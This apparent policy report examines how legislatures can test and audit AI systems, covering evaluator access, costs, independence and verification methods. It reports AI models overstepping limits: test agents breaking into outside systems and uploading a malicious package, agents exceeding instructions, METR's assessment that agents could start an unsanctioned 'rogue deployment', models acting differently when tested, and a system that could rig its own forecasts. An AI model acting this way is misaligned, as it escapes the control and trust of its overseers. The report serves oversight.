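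Training records and logs are part of what Casper and colleagues call *outside-the-box* access. Training records might show an evaluator that the claims model was trained on only a dozen cases of a rare illness, which would explain its mistakes and suggest how to fix them. Internal test results would show what the company knew and when. Logs of real use would show whether the model behaves in the agency as it did in the tests, and how often officers overrule it.

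Evaluators with deeper access to a model still need to test it by asking questions and examining its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides direct evidence of how the particular system behaves. Training records describe how the company built the model, but they don't show how it will behave in use. Black-box tests are also easy to repeat and carry less risk of leaks than deeper access.

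A more recent proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four levels of assurance for audits of entire companies that build the most capable models. The best current audits reach the first level. At the second, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the risks of the organisation as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. A legislature that receives a favourable audit today therefore cannot rule out that the company misled the auditors.

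### Computing costs

The cost of computing depends heavily on the test. Suppose it costs 20 cents to run one disability claim through a model. Running 400 old claims ten times each, to see how much the decisions vary, would cost $800. Testing an AI agent on work that takes a skilled person a day is more expensive. At $50 a run, 200 tasks with ten runs each would cost $100,000 for one version of one model.

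METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, avoids much of this expense. According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to measure and bill for model use. A legislature would have to pay for its tests or require the company to pay. With de facto white-box access, however, it would not need to buy a computer cluster, because the model could stay on the company's machines.

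### Who does the testing now

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access in December 2025. Companies took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts that regulators rarely saw. Evaluators tended to test a model only once, although companies update their models often. A few government institutes had been given access to internal documents and to the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for their tests.

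The main American institute is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and in June 2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) puts its fiscal 2026 funding at up to $10 million. That is not much for the job. METR, a nonprofit, estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

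In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration began to favour testing models before their release, but *U.S. to evaluate upcoming models* notes that companies did not yet have to submit them. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September, including a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

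METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It also works with Britain's AI Security Institute, which is exempt from civil service pay limits. Public testers therefore draw on some of the same scarce specialists as AI companies do.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it highly robust.

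The companies had no right to veto that report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have left the project partway through without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how it designed the project and some of its judgement calls.

In a second project, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on staff, computing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

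METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to protect information that could help its competitors develop AI faster.

The private evidence gave a different impression from the public evidence. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

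Both versions could be accurate, but a legislator who read only the public one would probably have imagined a much slower increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

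### What a legislature can obtain by right

The British, American and European testing bodies all belong to the executive, so a legislature does not choose what they test. Its strongest claim is to their records. Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) could use its right to agencies' records to read the US centre's test results for a model, even if the developer considered them trade secrets.

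But GAO cannot order the centre to run a test, so it can read only existing results. Exceptions for intelligence records and internal deliberations also still limit its access. Informal reporting to the White House could limit its access further, since a conversation there may leave no record in the Commerce Department.

Members of the British and European parliaments can question ministers or the Commission, but the executive has a good deal of control over how much they learn.

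Legislatures have no regular claim on private evaluators' results. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A congressional committee could try to subpoena METR's private reports, but companies share secrets with METR because they trust it to keep them. The committee might get one revealing report, and METR might then lose its future access.

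### Laws that would open companies to testing

The European Union has the strongest powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, as of August 2, the European Commission could evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers belong to the Commission, the European Parliament would still need the Commission's cooperation to see the results of its evaluations.

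The United States has no equivalent law. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte to write the US centre into law, with $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew how much money or how many people the centre needed. The bill would make it harder for a president to close or redesign the centre, but the bill will lapse if it does not become law by January.

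Obernolte's broader draft with Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would combine a permanent centre with safety rules for the most capable models. It would also override many state AI laws. Legislators could have less information if the act removed disclosure rules before the federal replacements worked. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already impose some requirements on developers.

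The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require the US centre to evaluate models before release, because a requirement to test every model works only if the testers can keep up. Under the framework, the centre could not block a release, and a company could release its model if the centre missed its deadline.

METR's project at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the staff that such a deadline might require. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. If a pre-release evaluation took the same effort and the centre had four weeks, it would need about seven people for each model. If three companies released models in the same month, it would need 21. An agency with only enough staff for an average month would miss deadlines in busy months, and companies might learn to time their releases for those months.

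There is also disagreement about who should run the tests. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the technology. Several of them work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that might get some of this work. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that there are only about five leading companies to assess, so using a government body could be faster than first building an industry of auditors. One body can manage that number if it can pay enough to keep its staff.

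The other main proposal comes from an AI company, Anthropic. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests of the most dangerous abilities, including hacking and help with biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to placing outside evaluators inside the company with access like that of its employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks.

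In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR as the first team and said that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in set categories, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

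SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors, arguing that METR has too few people and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. The second objection is hard to answer while the arrangement is voluntary, because Anthropic could end it after a bad report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

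In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. The others cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on self-improving AI, and the overall pace of development. If Congress enacted this principle, companies could no longer withdraw evaluators' access at will. To benefit directly, Congress would have to require the evaluators to report to it as well as to the executive.

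### When models under test broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke into outside organisations' systems while companies were testing the models' hacking skills. Anthropic's September review covers four cases that the company had disclosed since the end of July. The test instructions given to its Claude models described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to conceal what they did.

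CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins. OpenAI agents were involved in a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI published its own report on the breach in August. Сизов writes that cases of agents going beyond their instructions had become public every week or two since late August.

An organisation that a model breaks into may notice the intrusion, but its own records won't show what instructions the model had, whether the model was treating the environment as a simulation, or how many similar attempts failed elsewhere. The testing company has that information. Anthropic's finding that its models concealed nothing may well be right, but a legislator could check it only with the full logs and the models' reasoning.

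The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how thoroughly each company searches and how much it discloses. Suppose one company searches all its logs and reports four break-ins, while another searches a tenth of its logs and reports one. If the second company's other logs are similar, it has had about ten. A legislature that punished companies according to the number of incidents they reported would punish the first company more, even though it searched more thoroughly.

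Outsiders produced some of the evidence. METR investigated how the agents in the Hugging Face case behaved, and British government testers reported a separate incident with a Claude model. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluating its models. But METR's investigation was brief, and government testers normally learn only about the tests they run themselves.

The EU's AI Act may not cover these tests either. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on sale but might have to rely on the company's account of how it behaved in the laboratory before release.

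### Three arrangements for a legislature

A legislature that wants its own test results could set up a testing unit, give itself a legal right to other people's raw results, or pay outsiders to run tests. The costs below are rough estimates based on the Office of Technology Assessment's final cost per post, about $315,000 in today's money. The estimate for commissioned tests uses triple that rate, to allow for specialists' pay and the contractor's overheads, and assumes as much work as METR's project at Anthropic.

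| Arrangement | Rough cost | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own testing unit | $6.3 million a year for 20 people, plus computing | Perhaps years to build, then days or weeks per test | Any system that the law requires companies to open |
| Right to others' raw results | $1.3 million a year for four people | Days, if someone has already run the test | Only what others chose to test |
| Commissioned tests | About $500,000 each, plus computing | About three months, plus time to agree a contract | Whatever access the contractor can get |

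A right to raw test results would give a legislature the most for its money, since a summary can hide where the failures are. Suppose a company says its claims system is 96 per cent accurate, and the system gets 960 of 1,000 test cases right. The individual results might show that 30 of the 40 mistakes were among the 60 applicants with a rare illness. The system would then be wrong about half of those applicants and about 1 per cent of everyone else, a pattern that four specialists could find in an afternoon.

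The right of access should cover the company's tests, the executive's tests and private evaluators' unredacted reports. Legislators often leak, so only a few cleared staff should read the most sensitive material, perhaps in a secure room. Brundage and colleagues already propose that full audit reports go to some regulators.

Companies might respond by testing less or recording less of what they find. A law could limit this by requiring every provider to run a list of tests and keep the results. It could not make a company look for a problem nobody had thought of, so the legislature would still need a way to order new tests.

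The legislature could commission tests without employing specialists all year. To get an answer by the beginning of December, when members vote on the claims system, it would have to start the eleven weeks of work by mid-September and the contract talks well before that. It would also need someone on staff who could write the questions and recognise a weak study. The contractor might be a university team, which could run open models on the National AI Research Resource, a shared federal computing programme that another of Obernolte's bills would make permanent. To test a company's private model, the contractor would need the company's permission unless the law required access.

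A legislature would have the most control if it had its own testing unit. The unit could run hidden test claims within days of every update, and could investigate systems that neither the executive nor the companies wanted anyone to examine. In the United States, it would be easier to place the unit in GAO than in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which the 1972 act bars from running test facilities. But the unit would have to compete with AI companies for staff. It would also be wise to test models on the companies' computers, since model weights are an attractive target for hackers and a legislature has little experience protecting them.

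For a legislature with no testing capacity, the right to raw results and a fund for commissioned tests are a better first step than a full testing unit. Excluding computing costs, employing four specialists and commissioning three tests would cost about $2.8 million a year, less than half as much as a unit of 20 people. The unit would be cheaper only if the legislature needed more than about ten tests a year. It might still choose to pay for a unit sooner if every available contractor depended on the AI companies for access.

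## Financial and personal independence from the AI provider

A legislature that commissions a test of the disability claims system will probably hire people who know the AI industry well. The system's AI provider may have paid them for earlier work. Some may own shares in the provider or hope to work there, and the provider may ask to see their report before legislators do. Any of these can lead evaluators to soften a report without writing anything untrue.

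### Who pays and who chooses

Suppose the claims company pays an evaluator $500,000 a year, and a harsh report would cut the evaluator's chance of getting next year's job from 90 to 30 per cent. An honest but harsh report would then cost the evaluator $300,000 in expected revenue. A rule against tying the fee to the findings would not remove this cost, because the company could pay the full fee for this year's report and hire someone else next year. If an official instead chose the evaluator at random each year from four qualified firms, each firm would have a 25 per cent chance of next year's job regardless of what it had reported.

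The best evidence that such changes work comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required the plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and each new auditor also wanted to please them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

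### The experiment in Gujarat

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 stayed under the existing ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

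Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, with most readings just below it, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut that by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

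About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.41. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that difference is about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants that discharged their water without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30.

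Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. An AI company would likewise have little to fear from an honest evaluation if the legislature never acted on one.

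The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not tell how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The study was also too short to show whether auditors and the people checking them would eventually start to collude. A tentative estimate put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

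### What carries over to AI

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | An official draws an evaluator by lot from a qualified list | The list would be short, and evaluators need time to learn a company's systems |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Providers pay a levy into a fund that a public body spends | The cost of a proper test varies greatly between systems |
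| Repeat measurements | A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests | Two honest teams may get different results |
| Bonus for accuracy | Evaluators earn more if the second team confirms their results | An evaluator who finds a fault that the second team misses looks inaccurate |

This approach suits the disability claims system fairly well, because experienced officers can decide a claim again much as a technician can measure smoke again. If an evaluator falsified ten results and a second team repeated a random fifth of all the tests, the team would have about an 89 per cent chance of checking at least one of the ten. For the most advanced models, evaluators have fewer agreed measurements to repeat. A bonus for matching the second team might then encourage everyone to run the same safe tests, so a legislature would do better not to offer one.

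Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, but there are only a few leading AI companies and a few organisations that can test their models. Randomly assigning one of three evaluators to each company would still stop the company from rewarding leniency, if all three were willing to work for any company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year when a client's business takes a long time to learn, as in financial auditing.

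A levy would be affordable. At the earlier estimate of $500,000 per commissioned test, excluding computing, testing each of five companies twice a year would cost $5 million a year, or $1 million per company. For the claims system, the purchase contract could instead require the company to pay the audit office a fixed fee.

Participation also has to be compulsory. In each year of the experiment, about three in ten plants filed no audit, and the researchers suspected that under the old rules the non-filers included especially dirty plants. If AI companies can choose whether to take part, those with the most to hide may opt out.

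### Evaluators who need the company's consent

METR has removed most of its direct financial ties to AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, refuses money from AI companies and does not accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free computing from the companies. By contrast, Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Under the same policy, it refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

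Apollo's approach has some advantages, because a fee in a contract is easier to see than a favour and steady income lets an evaluator hire more people. But its rules cover the payment for each job and do not stop a company from choosing a gentler evaluator next time. METR takes no fee but has a similar problem, because it cannot do its work unless companies let it in. A company that can end an evaluator's access has much the same power as a factory that can change its auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, acknowledged that METR had no formal arrangements guaranteeing access and said that outside evaluators needed them.

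METR published its warning about rogue deployments, which suggests that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings under these conditions. But METR needed to be invited back, and nobody knows what it would have published otherwise. A legal right of access would remove much of that doubt, and would remove more if it belonged to whichever evaluator the lottery chose rather than to METR.

### Where evaluators come from and where they go next

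Evaluators often come from AI companies because many of the people who understand the models best work there. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, the head of METR, explains that METR has to compete with the companies for staff. A former employee may still own shares in the company being evaluated. If an evaluator holds $2 million in shares and a harsh report would lower their price by 1 per cent, the evaluator would lose $20,000. Apollo Research excludes people with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of it. A legislature could instead let them sell their shares, but employees of a private company cannot always sell.

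Old friendships and habits of thought are harder to remove than financial ties. In the Gujarat study by Duflo and colleagues, audit firms that had misreported became much more honest when their incentives changed. That makes the research they cite, which argues that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, look too pessimistic. However, the Gujarat auditors spent about a day at a plant on each visit, whereas METR's researchers have offices and laptops at Anthropic. Rotating some of the team each year would bring in people who had not grown used to the company's explanations, while the rest kept their knowledge of its systems.

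Hopes of a future job can matter more than past employment. An evaluator who wants to work for the company being evaluated has a reason to impress it, though skill at finding faults might also impress it. A cooling-off period would ban evaluators from joining a company for, say, a year after judging its product. If the job paid $400,000 a year more than the evaluator earned, the delay would cost the evaluator that much, and good candidates might refuse to become evaluators. The legislature could pay them for part of the year or limit the ban to companies whose systems they had judged. But there are only about five leading AI companies, so an experienced evaluator might soon have judged all of them.

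Staff borrowed from an AI company are not financially independent of it, because they have jobs there to return to. Transformer describes British government fellowships that encourage people in industry to spend a year in the public sector. An engineer on such a fellowship should not judge their employer's model, or a rival's, since the employer would benefit from a bad report on a competitor. They could still help design tests or teach other staff how to read training records.

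### Who can edit or delay the report

An evaluator's accurate findings can still mislead members if the company decides what those members see. In METR's early 2026 project, for example, each of the four companies received a private report, then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish. The companies also saw a draft of the public report a week before publication.

METR opened the report by stating that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is more useful than blacked-out text with no explanation, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what is important, which METR itself calls subjective. METR also says that companies removed some interesting supporting details that the report does not mention.

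Confidentiality also means fewer colleagues can notice a softened conclusion, because METR lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's answers. A second reader with full access, perhaps from the audit office, would be more likely to notice if the team toned down a finding.

Legislatures can guarantee publication by settling the terms before testing starts. The contract for the claims evaluation could set a publication date in November, give the company ten working days to correct mistakes, and list the few kinds of information the company may ask to remove, such as claimants' medical details. The audit office would decide each request, mark every removal in the public report, and show the full text to cleared legislative staff. Without a fixed date, the company could keep raising objections until members had voted in December.

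A public register would reveal evaluations that never produce a report. Evaluators would register each project before starting it, so if a company gave four teams access and only three published, members could ask why. Without the register, members might never hear about most failures, as in the earlier example of selective reporting.

### Lobbying and company briefings

Even an independent evaluation has to compete with what AI companies tell legislators directly. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), lobbying firms in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and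 September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the same three months, Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. That is about what House Democrats have requested to run a revived Office of Technology Assessment for a year, though Meta also lobbies on subjects other than AI. Moran (2026) says in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which would be more than 350 people.

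Some AI companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among the subjects on which Anthropic spent nearly $2 million lobbying in the second quarter. But a company that wants regulation still has a stake in which rules Congress chooses and how well its products appear to meet them.

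Briefings are an easy way to influence members because they offer expertise members need. Samuel Hammond points out in Transformer that Nvidia has many chip experts but also earns money from the chip sales that Congress may restrict. Members would lose useful knowledge by refusing to meet these experts, but they could ask companies to put their main factual claims in writing, then have a support body check those claims before a vote. Kevin Kosar similarly wants someone who can help legislators understand "what they're not being told".

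### Fellows in members' offices

Technology fellowships bring experts into Congress without Congress paying for them. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical skills and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks. Its fellowships are fully funded.

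Critics say whoever pays for the fellows may gain influence over the laws they work on. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight accuses the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress" and calls this a conflict of interest. Horizon replies that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology.

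Tax filings only partly support the charge. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, and the three largest funders are charitable organisations, not AI companies. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million. The National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $14 million between them. Both distribute money on behalf of individual donors, so nearly half of the total comes from people whom the filings do not identify. Some of them could own shares in AI companies, and donors with no financial interest may still have strong views on AI policy.

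Fellows could also be influenced by the jobs they hope to get next. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* states that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. That is reassuring if they work in government, but a job in an AI company's policy department would also count as staying in policy.

The case for fellowships is that without them, an office often has no technical expertise and has to rely on company briefings. Kosar told Transformer that even industry-funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. A fellow with one possible conflict of interest is probably less of a risk than an aide who cannot tell when a company's figures don't support its claims.

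Still, fellows should not work on a bill in which their funder or former employer has a direct stake, and the public should be able to see who pays them. Congress could remove the funding problem by paying the fellows itself. At $200,000 each for salary and benefits, 20 fellows would cost $4 million a year, less than Meta spent on lobbying in three months. The fellowship programmes could still recruit and train them.

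### When the government also wants a good report

An evaluation can be independent of the company and still depend on a government that wants the system to succeed. An unfavorable report on the benefits department's claims system would embarrass the minister as well as lose the company its contract. If the department ran the lottery for choosing evaluators, it could leave demanding ones off the list before the draw.

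The Gujarat experiment did not test that danger. The regulator had helped design the new system and believed the existing reports were useless. The researchers assigned and paid the auditors themselves. An agency that relied on the plants for an essential service might have been less keen to find out how much they polluted.

Public money creates a similar tie for private evaluators. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Public money reduces METR's need for help from AI companies, but the European Parliament should not rely only on METR to check whether the AI Office has judged a model correctly.

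Companies and officials also deal with each other on many other matters. POGO notes that contracts and regulatory approvals can affect an AI company's success. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbyists met officials from the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter of 2026. The American testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. Such meetings are normal and do not show that anyone influenced a test, but a public log of contacts between companies and the centre's staff would help Congress judge whether anyone had.

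For the claims system, the audit office could hold the fund and choose the evaluator by lot from a list approved by the committee's senior members from both parties. The department could correct factual mistakes in the draft on the same terms as the company, but could not remove findings or delay publication.

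## Evaluating a system more capable than its evaluators

Evaluators who are independent of the provider and the government may still be worse at the task than the AI system they are judging. The blind re-check of disability claims relies on experienced officers usually deciding correctly. Suppose officers get 90 per cent of claims right, the system gets 99 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a re-check of 400 claims, the officers would disagree with the system about 43 times, but the system would be wrong in only about four of those cases. Counting each disagreement as a system error, the auditors would report an error rate of 11 per cent when the true rate was 1 per cent.

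The difficulty grows if the legislature lets an AI system set policy as well as decide individual claims. Such a system might decide which conditions qualify for benefit and which retraining programmes to fund, and might have judged such questions better than any official for years. If an official then says the system has made a mistake, the official is probably wrong. To revoke the delegation, members would need evidence of failure that does not depend on anyone having better judgement than the system.

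### How a novice can choose between experts

Philosophers have studied a similar problem among people. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone with no expertise can have good reason to trust one expert over a rival. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

A novice cannot check most of the premises in an expert's argument, but can notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counts answering objections as an indirect sign of expertise, but warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show good coaching. A language model replies fluently within seconds whether it is right or wrong, so legislators should ignore its fluency, but they can still learn from an objection it repeatedly fails to answer.

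Agreement among experts adds evidence only when they reach their views at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word, because they would agree just as readily if the guru were wrong. Several AI models trained on similar data may be more like these followers than like independent scientists.

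The closest thing an AI model has to a credential is a test score. Human credentials show that established experts judged someone competent by their own standards, but it is hard to write such an exam for a candidate who knows more than the examiners. METR is running into this difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model by its "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, but the paper warns that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

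One reason is that people have to do the tasks too, to show how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two specialist attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. The results would still be rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's figures and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every alternative method. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be 12 hours or 62. A legislature can therefore be fairly sure that models are improving quickly without knowing how capable any one of them is.

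A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites research finding that 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of studies sponsored by drug companies. An AI model's provider has revenue to protect and decides how to train the model. Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because consulting more experts then gives false reassurance. AI providers compete with each other, but they all benefit if governments buy more AI.

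Goldman thinks track records may be the best of his five kinds of evidence for judging experts. It takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the prediction was right. A novice who sees enough such successes has good reason to trust astronomers without learning astronomy. An AI model's track record applies only to the version that produced it, which the provider may replace within months. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a record from real use is better evidence than one from testing.

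### Comparing outcomes

Members can judge a policy by its results if some people are subject to a different one. Suppose the AI system chooses retraining courses for 10,000 randomly selected jobseekers, and officials choose for another 10,000. A year later, 50 per cent of the system's group and 52 per cent of the officials' group have jobs. The two-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so members could conclude that the system had done worse, even if its reasons sounded good. With only 400 people in each group, the margin would be about seven points, and members could conclude very little from the same difference.

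In the Gujarat experiment, researchers used this method to show that the new audit rules cut false reports by about 80 per cent, without needing to follow any auditor's reasoning.

A comparison group suits decisions that a government makes many times for similar people or places, such as decisions about benefit claims, training courses and tax reminders. It is little use for a defence treaty or a national interest rate, because these apply to the whole country and leave no separate group to compare. It also shows only which of two options did better, so a system could outperform the officials and still be far from the best available.

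### Scoring forecasts

When a legislature cannot split a decision between two groups, it can have the system predict the consequences and then score the predictions. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Suppose the system makes ten budget forecasts, each with 90 per cent confidence, and six come true. Its score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25, so the system's overconfidence made its forecasts score worse than uninformative ones.

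Checking forecasts against outcomes works well for hospital admissions, tax receipts or the number of benefit claims, where the outcome is known within a year or two. It works less well for predictions of reoffending, like those of the Dutch probation software, because a court can check them fully only for people it releases. Similarly, a legislature can check a forecast only for the policy it adopts, so the system's claim that the alternative would have been worse stays untested.

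A system with power over the result can also make its own forecast come true. If it predicts that spending on disability benefit will fall by 5 per cent, it can refuse more claims. Someone else should therefore choose the questions, store the answers and measure the outcomes.

### Checking proofs by machine

A machine-checked proof lets a person with little mathematical skill rely on a result from a much stronger mathematician, who may be an AI model. The mathematician writes every step in a formal language, and a separate program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Members' experts would need to trust that program and understand the statement it had confirmed, but they could skip the proof.

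A benefit form with 60 yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion billion combinations of answers. A computer testing a million combinations a second would need over 36,000 years to try them all. A proof could show, for example, that the payment software never pays less than the legal minimum for any combination. Random testing gives much weaker assurance because it can easily miss a rare fault.

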